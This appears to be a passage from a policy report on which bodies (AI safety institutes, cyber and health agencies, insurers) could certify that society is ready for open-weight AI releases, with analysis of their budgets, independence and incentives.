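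Suppose CAISI spends half its budget on these tests and each specialist costs $400,000 a year, including computing and overheads. NIST (2026) plans to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. The House draft would provide $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

| Annual budget | Specialists for testing | Untested with teams of 6 | Untested with teams of 18 |
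|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (now) | 12 | 40% (2 teams) | 100% (no full team) |
| $28 million (NIST's plan) | 35 | 4% (5 teams) | 67% (1 team) |
| $100 million (House draft) | 125 | under 1% (20 teams) | 1% (6 teams) |

The larger teams are probably closer to the size that certification would need, because a proper test of an open-weight model includes further training and takes separate specialists for cyber, biology and fraud. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a "limited" CAISI that runs basic evaluations and writes baseline standards would cost $26 million a year. NIST's plan would therefore pay for little more than this limited version.

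Even with more money, an institute might not be able to hire enough specialists. Khan expects computing to be relatively cheap, because most tests only involve running a model, and thinks competing with industry salaries will be harder. The House draft would let CAISI pay some experts more than government limits usually allow.

Under OpenAI's rule, a developer loses nothing when the centre is short of staff, and the public bears the risk. If a missed deadline meant that the model had to wait, a centre with one team and work for two would fall further behind every month, and the delay would become an indefinite ban. Developers would then have a strong reason to lobby for a larger CAISI.

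Chinese companies made all five models in the count. A US law could not easily make them submit weights in advance, so CAISI would often start work on their models on the day of release, which is too late for a certificate.

### Whom the institutes depend on

An institute can test a model before release only if the developer hands it over, so a certifier without legal powers would have to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it judged. New York's new state testing centre has no early access and, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, can study only what companies disclose publicly.

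British resilience work also relies on the developers. Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models to support the biosecurity programme. That is more than the government's £165 million, although the companies set the price of their own credits. The credits do not go to AISI, but accepting them might make the government less willing to let AISI offend the companies.

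The institutes also belong to governments that promote the industry. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* introduced CAISI as "pro-innovation", and NIST justifies the larger budget partly by the goal of American "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The department's aims therefore give CAISI an incentive to find that the country could not cope with a Chinese release but could cope with an American one. Budd, who wants CAISI to keep publishing, praises it for exposing weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

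HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the security spending in the same package as support for British AI firms. UK ministers also have a conflict of interest over readiness itself, because they run many of the defences, and a certificate covering hospitals and benefit payments would be a judgement on the government's own services.

Most people with the right skills come from the companies. Khan thinks movement between laboratories and government is almost unavoidable, and that it makes rules on recusal and cooling-off periods necessary. OpenAI's blueprint recommends temporary postings in government but mentions no such rules. People also move from government to companies. Jake Taylor, who established the US centre, now runs the company Axiomatic AI. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he argues that the capacity to check AI systems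 is not growing as fast as their capabilities.

Developers could influence a certificate by helping to write the tests. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its methods for measuring self-improving AI with AI companies. Khan thinks some of that help is unavoidable, but that the public body should have the final say on the tests, publish its methods and have others validate them. Otherwise the government would lend its reputation to the industry's definition of what is dangerous.

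Political direction is the most visible problem in Washington. Two former government officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that officials had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen, but more money would not make the centre easier to trust as a certifier if it were less free to publish.

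UK AISI has been more open, though it is also close to ministers. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November the institute published a letter from its directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They told him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

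Publishing such a blunt assessment is a good sign, but Burnham had asked for the letter to be published and used it to argue for an international agreement. Its publication is no evidence that the institute could publish a finding that ministers disliked, such as that NHS hospitals were not ready for an open model.

### Why the institutes do not regulate

UK AISI describes itself as "a research organisation" within its department and says its purpose is to do research that lets others govern AI. Unlike a researcher, who can report that a result is uncertain, a regulator has to make and defend a decision even when the evidence is uncertain. In their letter, the directors said they had found no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

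Companies might also share less with a body that could stop their products. Budd credits CAISI's partnerships with the leading laboratories for making its staff a trusted resource. Ros Taylor's PoliticsHome article *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

This argument is weaker for open weights, since a developer that plans to publish the weights has less to hide from a tester. It might still withhold its training methods, its internal safety tests and early access. A government could also require access by law and leave the release decision to someone else. The institute would then not have to act as a regulator or depend on developers' goodwill.

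### Could the international network issue a shared finding?

Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members could reach a shared finding about a model's capability because they can all run the same tests on the same published weights, as the UK and US institutes did with Kimi K3. A finding the members agreed on would be harder to dismiss as one government's commercial policy.

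Britain is trying to extend that cooperation. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street opened AISI's expertise to other countries and promised details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. A country without an institute could use AISI's results for the part of its certificate that describes the model.

Each country's readiness would have to be assessed separately, and a foreign team could inspect a country's defences only by invitation, as in WHO's reviews of epidemic preparedness. A single certificate for all members would be accurate only if the least prepared member could cope with the release. It would also not cover China, which is not a member and whose companies publish many of the strongest open models.

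The network cannot require members to share evidence. If the NSA's director kept the US cyber results secret, the other members would have to rely on their own tests or sign a finding without seeing all the evidence for it.

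## Could cybersecurity, health and other sector agencies do it?

The agencies that protect networks and public health know far more about defences than the AI safety institutes. However, most of them see only what hospitals, companies and local governments report, and few can order anyone to fix a fault. They would also be judging defences that they or their ministers are responsible for.

The table compares six sector agencies. The EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) advises member states. In the US health department, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) runs the national medical stockpile, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks disease. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) tracks outbreaks and advises on the response.

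| Agency | What it can observe | What it can order | Capacity, 2025–2026 | Knowledge of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Federal civilian networks; others that enrol or report | Patching by federal civilian agencies | 2,389 staff in January 2026, after heavy losses | Helps run a classified process for judging models' cyber skills |
| NCSC | Incidents that victims report; systems whose owners sign up | Nothing; sector regulators hold the powers | Funded largely through the intelligence agencies' budget | Forecasts how AI will change cyberattacks |
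| ENISA | National reports; exploited flaws that manufacturers report | Nothing; national authorities hold the powers | Just over 100 staff, roughly €27 million a year | Threat reports and guidance |
| ASPR | Stockpiles; hospitals that take its grants | Terms of its own grants and contracts | Department announced a merger into the CDC in March 2025 | Mainly biological threats |
| CDC | Cases that states share; wastewater samples | Quarantine at borders and between states | About 2,400 job cuts announced in 2025 | Disease modelling |
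| UKHSA | Diseases that doctors and laboratories must report | Little directly; ministers and courts hold most powers | Several thousand staff | Mainly disease surveillance |

### Cyber agencies depend on access

CISA has a close view of federal networks. In June 2026 it issued a directive on which flaws federal agencies must fix first. The ranking depends on whether a machine is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and what a successful attack lets them do (CISA, 2026). Agencies must let CISA scan their systems and must confirm every quarter which internet addresses they expose. In some cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch, which a patching rate would not show.

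With that evidence, CISA could write a certificate for federal civilian networks. The directive does not bind contractors, although agencies must review their contracts with them, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). CISA only "strongly encourages" others to follow it, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Even federal agencies were not penalised for missing the deadlines in an earlier directive, which only made them report which known flaws they had fixed, according to SecurityWeek.

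For systems outside government, CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites broad legal authority to detect flaws in critical infrastructure and receive information about them. CISA can also subpoena internet providers to learn who owns an exposed machine so it can warn the owner, but it cannot make the owner install a fix.

Some sector regulators can certify readiness in their own sectors. Operators of the main US electricity grid must meet cybersecurity standards and can be fined for violations. Oversight of water systems is weaker. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to cover cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry groups sued, a court put the instruction on hold, and the agency withdrew it that October. An American certifier could therefore use inspection records for large power companies but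 would have much less evidence on a small town's waterworks.

The NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has a good view of serious attacks. It handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025 and classed 204 as nationally significant, up from 89 a year earlier. Those figures give little information about organisations that were attacked but didn't contact the NCSC. Sector regulators, such as Ofgem for energy, can inspect essential services and fine them under rules from 2018. In May 2025 the NCSC forecast a divide by 2027 between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. A readiness certificate would need the same kind of judgment as that forecast, with numbers for each sector and a named model capability.

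ENISA may soon have better data on repairs than either of them. From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their products to ENISA and a national response team within 24 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. ENISA could use these reports to work out how long manufacturers take to produce a fix. The reports would not show when a hospital installed the fix, and they leave out flaws that nobody has yet exploited.

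### CISA is rebuilding after losing a third of its staff

A certifier also needs enough people to keep its evidence current. CISA lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first months of President Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that they included members of its red teams, who stage attacks to find weaknesses. Such attacks would supply much of the evidence for a cyber certificate.

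CISA has since added more than 200 people and expects over 400 more in the coming months, according to a White House release described by IBTimes UK. If nobody else left, that would replace about 600 of the 1,000 who did. New staff cannot always start quickly, and in September about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

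But the administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut 867 positions at CISA, including 120 of the 145 in the division that manages voluntary partnerships, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs*. MeriTalk gives the total reduction as $386 million, while ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* puts it at around $700 million. The partnerships matter to certification because CISA has few other ways to learn about private networks. Congress may reject the cuts, but a certifier whose staffing can change this much in two years would have trouble promising to reassess its findings on time.

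### Gold Eagle has not published repair times

A cyber certificate would have to state how long flaws remain unfixed after they are found. The most likely American source of that figure is Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for flaws found with AI that the White House launched on 14 July 2026. It receives reports through VINCE, an existing platform run by a Carnegie Mellon University institute, checks them, removes duplicates and helps direct fixes to the affected organisations.

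The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but did not say how many had been received or fixed, or how long repairs took. Accounts of the programme up to early September don't include these figures either. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, urged officials to establish a baseline at once, "or nobody will ever know if this helped", according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

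A certifier would need to know the share of flaws still open one day, one week and one month after they were reported, because average repair times usually leave out flaws that haven't been fixed. Suppose Gold Eagle receives 100 flaws, and vendors fix 60 of them in five days on average while the other 40 are still open after three months. The average repair time would be five days, even though 40 per cent of the flaws could still be used. The certifier would also need separate figures for when fixes are released and when they are installed. Gold Eagle could record the releases, but only operators and scanning firms could supply the installation figures.

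Even good figures from Gold Eagle would cover only part of the problem, because taking part is voluntary. Dan Lorenc told Cybersecurity Dive that he did not expect people to report to Gold Eagle first, though the security company he runs, Chainguard, has one of several rival coordination projects. Moussouris also doubted the programme's capacity, saying that the Carnegie Mellon group lacked the money for enough analysts and that reports could wait for weeks or months without more analysts. Companies may also hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes a former government security chief who wants clearer legal protection for those that do. The main protections for sharing such information were due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress renewed them, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes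 Flight*.

It is also unclear who would answer for the figures. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not named the agency that would run its daily operations, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). By September, *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* listed the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as its managers. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order them. National Law Review reports that the executive order behind it rules out mandatory licensing of AI models, so officials could not use Gold Eagle's data under that order to make a developer delay a release.

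Repair work is growing fast. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, about 14 times its usual monthly number, and attributed the increase to AI-driven bug hunting, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). That brought its total for the year to more than 4,000. So far that year, CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, about one for every 150 fixed.

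A hospital with little staff time can sensibly start with those 26. The catalogue is a weaker guide for a certifier because it lists flaws that attackers have already exploited, and a new open-weight model might let them exploit many of the others within hours. Although the catalogue is short, organisations fully fixed only 38 per cent of its flaws in 2024 and a smaller share in 2025, according to Verizon figures cited by the security firm Tenable.

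### Health agencies see outbreaks better than DNA orders

Health agencies are good at noticing outbreaks. In the United States, each state decides which diseases doctors must report, and states share the cases with the CDC voluntarily. In England, doctors and laboratories have a legal duty to report certain diseases. A certifier could use either system's records to see how quickly familiar infections were detected in the past, but an engineered pathogen might look different, so those times might not apply to it.

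There is much less evidence on the supply of dangerous DNA. ASPR wrote the federal screening guidance for DNA suppliers in 2023, but the guidance is voluntary. An MIT team has done the kind of test a certifier would need. With the FBI's approval, it ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A certifier would have missed this result if it had relied on how many suppliers said they followed the guidance. A health agency could commission the same test every year.

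Hospital capacity is easier to influence because governments pay for much of the care. Hospitals must have emergency plans and run regular exercises to be paid by Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. But the agency that runs Medicare is separate from ASPR and the CDC, so a biological certificate would need evidence from at least three parts of one department.

The administration asked Congress to cut the CDC's budget by roughly half for fiscal year 2026 and to end ASPR's grants for hospital preparedness. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Supporters of mRNA vaccines value them because manufacturers can adapt them quickly to a new virus, but the health secretary argued that they did not protect well enough against respiratory infections. If the department had to certify that it was ready for an engineered virus,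 it would have to judge the effect of its own decision to cancel these projects.

### The process for deciding which flaws to disclose

US agencies with opposed interests make joint security decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which might be a model for sharing a certifier's work. When an agency discovers a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, they decide whether the government should tell the maker, so it can be fixed, or keep the flaw secret for spying, police work or military operations. The White House published the rules in November 2017.

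Ten bodies sit on the review board: the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the Central Intelligence Agency, the budget office, and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. An official on the National Security Council staff chairs the process, and the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, runs the secretariat. A case goes through these steps:

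1. The agency that found the flaw submits it, and the secretariat notifies the others within one business day.
2. The others have five business days to say whether they agree with the submitting agency's recommendation to disclose or withhold.
3. If they disagree, they discuss the case, and the board tries to reach consensus. Otherwise it decides by majority vote.
4. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
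5. The government normally tells the maker within seven business days of a decision to disclose. The board reconsiders each withheld flaw every year.

The criteria cover defence, intelligence and operational value, commercial effects, and relations with other countries. On defence, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely others are to find the flaw. On intelligence and operational value, it considers how useful the flaw is for operations and whether another method would work.

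The main objection is that some agencies on the board use the flaws they judge. In the best-known case, which predates the published rules, the NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before its attack tool leaked. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack, which used the tool, disrupted about a third of NHS hospital trusts in England. The board still has no permanent seat for a health department.

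Defenders of the process reply that the government discloses most of what it finds. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure does not show whether the other 9 per cent were the most dangerous, or how long the agency used a flaw before disclosing it. The first public figures for the joint process, covering 2023, include 39 disclosures but not the number of flaws withheld, so outsiders cannot calculate a disclosure rate.

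Withheld flaws would also make a readiness certificate less accurate. A scan can show that 91 per cent of hospitals have installed every available patch, but there is no patch for a flaw that the government has kept secret. RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of a stock of secret flaws each year. Their data predates models that can search code by themselves, so the rate could now be much higher. A capable open-weight release would raise it further, so the board would have to reconsider its stock before any certificate relied on patching rates.

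The NSA's director is also a member of Gold Eagle's clearinghouse, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. Under the 2017 rules, flaws that security researchers report for rapid disclosure do not go to the VEP board. Gold Eagle's launch statement does not explain what happens to flaws that the government's own AI tools find. A certifier that included the NSA would gain access to the agency's threat intelligence, but the NSA would lose attack tools whenever defences improved.

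### Agencies would be grading their own work

In October 2016 Public Health England, UKHSA's predecessor, ran a three-day pandemic exercise called Cygnus. The exercise report found that the UK's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. This clear finding of unreadiness counts in favour of using public agencies. But the government did not publish the report until October 2020, several months into a real pandemic and after a newspaper had obtained a copy. An agency may therefore judge honestly and still be unable to warn the public, because ministers control publication.

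Officials who publish an unwelcome finding can also lose their jobs. President Trump dismissed CISA's first director, Christopher Krebs, in 2020 after Krebs publicly rejected claims that the presidential election had been stolen. In August 2025 the White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. She testified that she had refused to approve vaccine recommendations in advance, but the health secretary disputed her account.

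The opposite worry is that an agency would exaggerate unreadiness to get more money, since the body that finds a gap usually asks for the budget to fill it. CISA's recent history suggests that this incentive is weaker than the pressure from above. The administration sought cuts to the agency two years in a row, while lawmakers warned of growing threats. ITPro quotes the White House's claim that CISA had been "a hub in the Censorship Industrial Complex", a complaint about its past work on misinformation.

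An outside auditor could check for bias in either direction. In August 2026 several House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how staff cuts had affected CISA, the main federal cyber agency. They wrote that little was known about the effect (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). If Congress does not know how well CISA is working, it could hardly judge a certificate from the agency without such an audit.

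### Why officials may prefer to say "not ready"

Officials tend to get more blame for allowing a harm than for delaying a benefit, because victims of the harm are easier to identify. Drug approval is the best-studied example. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide, which caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. President Kennedy gave her an award. Patients who die because a good drug arrives late usually never learn that it could have saved them.

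Officials who expect more blame for harm than for delay could withhold a "ready" finding too often. Let *p* be the chance that the defences will fail, *H* the harm if they fail after a "ready" finding, and *D* the loss from delay if they would have held. An official who gives harm and delay the same weight should say "ready" when *p* is below *D*/(*D* + *H*), which is 50 per cent if the two losses are the same size. One who expects five times as much blame for the harm will use *D*/(*D* + 5*H*) instead, which is about 17 per cent. That official would delay release whenever the risk is between 17 and 50 per cent, even though releasing the model would have the lower expected loss.

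The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the US market fell from about 40 a year to about 16 after Congress tightened approval in 1962. Introductions also fell in Britain, so the law cannot explain the whole decline. The FDA's conventional test allows a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that does not work. In 2019, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving ineffective drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones. They calculated that the best limit would be 24 to 28 per cent for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little time and few alternatives, and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. The convention is therefore too cautious for some diseases and too lax for others, and simple fear of blame does not explain the laxness.

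Speeding up drug approval seems to have done more good than harm. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the resulting faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their highest estimate of the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 56,000 years.

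However, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in the same year that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal. The range of uncertainty was very wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, and FDA staff disputed the data. Even so, officials who fear missing a deadline may approve too quickly, just as officials who fear a scandal may approve too slowly.

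Pressure from patients also made the FDA faster. In 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated at its headquarters to demand quicker access to drugs. For new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010, Downing and colleagues found a median total review time of 322 days at the FDA, compared with 366 at its European counterpart and 393 in Canada. Officials who certify AI readiness would also hear from those who lose by waiting, since developers and trade groups already lobby for open weights. Under an administration that fears regulation will hold back American companies, a US official might expect more blame for delaying a release than for allowing one.

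Small hospitals and volunteer programmers, who could use an open model for defence, have less influence. In Commey's illustrative baseline, when a model is withheld, they wait on average four to five months longer than sophisticated attackers for a substitute. A certifier that wrongly declared society unready could therefore do the most harm to people who would never know that its decision was the cause.

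The FDA can withdraw a medicine that turns out to harm patients, and that power limited the losses that Philipson and colleagues counted. Nobody can recall published weights, so a certifier still has good reason to demand stronger evidence than a drug regulator does.

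## Could insurers do it?

An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, whereas an official who certifies too early or too late risks blame. If the insurer underestimates a danger, claims exceed premiums, and if it overestimates one, customers buy elsewhere. It also usually has to reassess the risk every year to set a new premium.

Insurers can also reduce the risks they assess. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways to do this, including inspections, discounts, deductibles, conditions of cover and refusal to insure. American car insurers tested how well vehicles protected people in crashes long before the federal road-safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout also cites a study in which drivers became 30 per cent safer when they let insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting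 Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI systems, but AIUC did not fund the research.

### Who would hold the policy?

Either the developer of an open-weight model, who might face lawsuits, or an organisation that attackers might hit could buy insurance.

Insurance for the developer would be harder to use as a check on a release. The Institute for Law & AI argued in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. Someone harmed in an attack made with GLM-5.3 would have to show which model the attackers used, then persuade a court that Z.ai should pay for a crime committed with an altered copy. If courts would not make the developer pay, its insurer would lose no money by misjudging the release, and the premium would not reflect the harm.

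Timing is another difficulty, because the insurer has nothing left to inspect once the weights are public. Claims may also arrive years later. An "occurrence" policy covers any incident during its term, so the insurer could still be paying decades later. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims that arrive while it is in force, so the insurer could stop renewing it when the harm began, but the weights would still be in circulation.

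A hospital is easier to insure because an insurer can scan its systems and renew its contract, and the policy can cover an attack whichever model the attackers used. But the hospital's insurer has no contract with the model's developer and no say over the release.

### Loss data and the size of the loss

Underwriters normally estimate future losses from past ones. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that there is little claims history for losses caused by AI. That history will quickly become outdated because open-weight models catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks within months. The risks an insurer priced can therefore change before a 12-month policy ends.

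Insurers also prefer to cover accidental losses. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist, all connected with AIUC, compare their approach to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building. But criminals, unlike fires, change tactics to get around precautions.

Insurers can sometimes price risks despite sparse data. Trout finds that they do fairly well at pricing dangers they have considered, even with wide uncertainty, and badly with dangers they have overlooked. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 in reasonable shape, while business-interruption insurers had not noticed their exposure and took heavy losses. Misuse of open-weight models is at least a known danger, so an insurer could try to model it.

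The size of the loss is harder to deal with, because a policy limit caps what the insurer pays but not the harm. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, spread over several policies. An essay in Noema describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people, a loss that would exceed any plausible policy and bankrupt the developer.

### How a shared flaw exhausts an insurer's capital

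Insurers can usually pay large claims because their clients do not all claim at once. An open-weight release makes simultaneous claims more likely, because every attacker gets the model on the same day and can use it to attack software that thousands of organisations run.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 organisations for up to $1 million a year each. It charges each $15,000 and holds $20 million in capital, so it can pay $35 million in claims. The table compares two patterns of loss with the same average.

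| | Separate break-ins | Mostly one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given client suffers an ordinary break-in | 1% a year | 0.4% a year |
| Chance that a shared flaw hits 300 clients at once | None | 2% a year |
| Average claims | $10 million a year | About $10 million a year |
| Usual year | About $10 million | About $4 million |
| Bad year | $20 million or more, about once in 300 years | Just over $300 million, once in 50 years |

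The insurer is very unlikely to fail if the break-ins are separate, but with the shared flaw, the bad year costs almost nine times what it can pay. To survive that year, it would need about $266 million in capital. If investors want a 10 per cent annual return on that money, the premium has to rise from $15,000 to about $37,000 before expenses, although the average loss has not changed.

The insurer would not see the problem in its own records. The chance of ten years passing without the shared flaw is 82 per cent, and in each of those years the insurer would pay out only about 27 per cent of its premiums. Trout treats a payout below 40 per cent as a sign that an insurer may be charging too much. Even if this insurer kept every dollar of profit for ten years, it would have less than half of what the bad year costs.

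Insurers can pass part of a large loss to reinsurers, the companies that insure them, but a flaw in widely used software can hit a reinsurer's clients in many countries at once. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from one failure. Trout's review cites a 2023 estimate that a once-in-250-years cyber catastrophe in the United States would cause $30 billion in insured losses. Munich Re figures reported by Reuters put the global cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025.

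A hurricane insurer has a new chance of avoiding disaster each season, but published weights remain in use after a bad year, so the same model could help attackers find another shared flaw the next year. An insurer covering these attacks can raise prices or leave the market, but its clients then lose cover when they most need it.

### What insurers excluded and sold in 2025–2026

Insurers have mostly reacted to AI by limiting their exposure. Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most US commercial insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages property. Verisk said the exclusions let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for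 Generative AI Exposures*.

The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The product-liability version, in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. That wording is not limited to AI that the policyholder uses, so an insurer might try to apply it when criminals cause harm with an open model. The insurer might not succeed, since Trout notes that courts tend to favour policyholders when wording is ambiguous.

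By July 2026, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, a lawyer told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). In November, Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence about AI risk, thought insurers were removing AI coverage from policies faster than they were adding it (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

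Cyber insurers have moved the other way. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, a 2026 opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that leading cyber insurers now state that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure. It also warns that a client with $5 million of cover might get only $500,000 for an AI claim, and that some insurers exclude events in which one AI failure harms many customers.

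Insurers that sell through the Lloyd's of London marketplace must exclude some of the attacks that a readiness certificate would most need to address. Since 31 March 2023, Lloyd's has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. Lloyd's updated the requirement in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), citing the systemic risk of such attacks. Open weights could make the exclusion harder to apply, because intelligence services and criminal gangs can download the same model, so its use would be weak evidence of who was behind an attack.

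Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell specialist insurance against AI models that perform badly, make things up or infringe copyright, according to Reuters. Munich Re's limit is $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The largest AI companies would pay for billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". None of the products Reuters describes insures a country against what strangers do with a published model.

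### AIUC-1 links an audit to a policy

AIUC has gone furthest in turning insurance into something like a certificate. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. According to Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard, it has more than 50 safeguards in six areas, outside tests every quarter, and a certificate that companies renew annually. The British standards body BSI also offers certification, which combines hostile testing with a structured audit, according to its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

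AIUC says its audit results determine the price and availability of its insurance, so safer systems get better terms (Insurance Journal, 2025). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared this to a car-insurance discount for airbags (Fortune, 2025). According to AiNews, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs obtained a policy on this basis, and certification required more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other tests.

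AIUC-1 certification suits a company that wants to reassure its customers about a particular agent. Criminals who strip the safeguards from an open model won't seek certification, and a certificate for someone else's agent doesn't cover their altered copy. AIUC-1 could still help defenders, such as a hospital choosing an AI tool to monitor its network.

### Has cyber insurance made its customers more secure?

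In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to help the cyber insurance market grow, hoping that insurers would identify the best protections and reward clients for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that the market grew but did little to strengthen its customers' security. Most insurers rely on questionnaires and set prices by revenue and industry, so a company that improves its defences may pay the same premium as before.

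A questionnaire can record that a company uses extra login checks but miss the old accounts where nobody switched them on. Underwriters interviewed for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) had the same worry, and one pointed out that a client could truthfully report having security training while its staff kept failing it. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) found only one known case of an insurer refusing to pay because a client had not followed the security practices in its contract. Insurers may have settled other cases privately, but the study infers that most never audit what clients tell them about their security.

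Theoretical models differ on whether insurance improves security. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) reviews models in which insurance makes a network less secure because clients who expect compensation spend less on protection. It also describes a model in which insurance improves security if clients perceive their risks in particular ways.

There is some evidence that insurers improve their clients' security. Tech Policy Press credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, a login check beyond the password, standard practice. Trout says insurers make more effort with large clients, especially those whose policies exceed about $100 million. Any benefit may therefore be smallest for the organisations least able to protect themselves, such as small clinics and town halls.

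Trout and the two sceptics also disagree about how well insurers understand cyber risk. Schwarcz and Wolff point to the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, which surprised insurers and led to steep price rises. Trout attributes the excess losses to the pandemic, and notes that insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of premiums in 2017, the year of two of the most damaging attacks on record. Even if Trout is right, insurers can do well overall without knowing which clients are secure, as Trout accepts. Total premiums can also fall because insurers have excluded more losses, so a certifier could not treat falling premiums as evidence that a country is safer.

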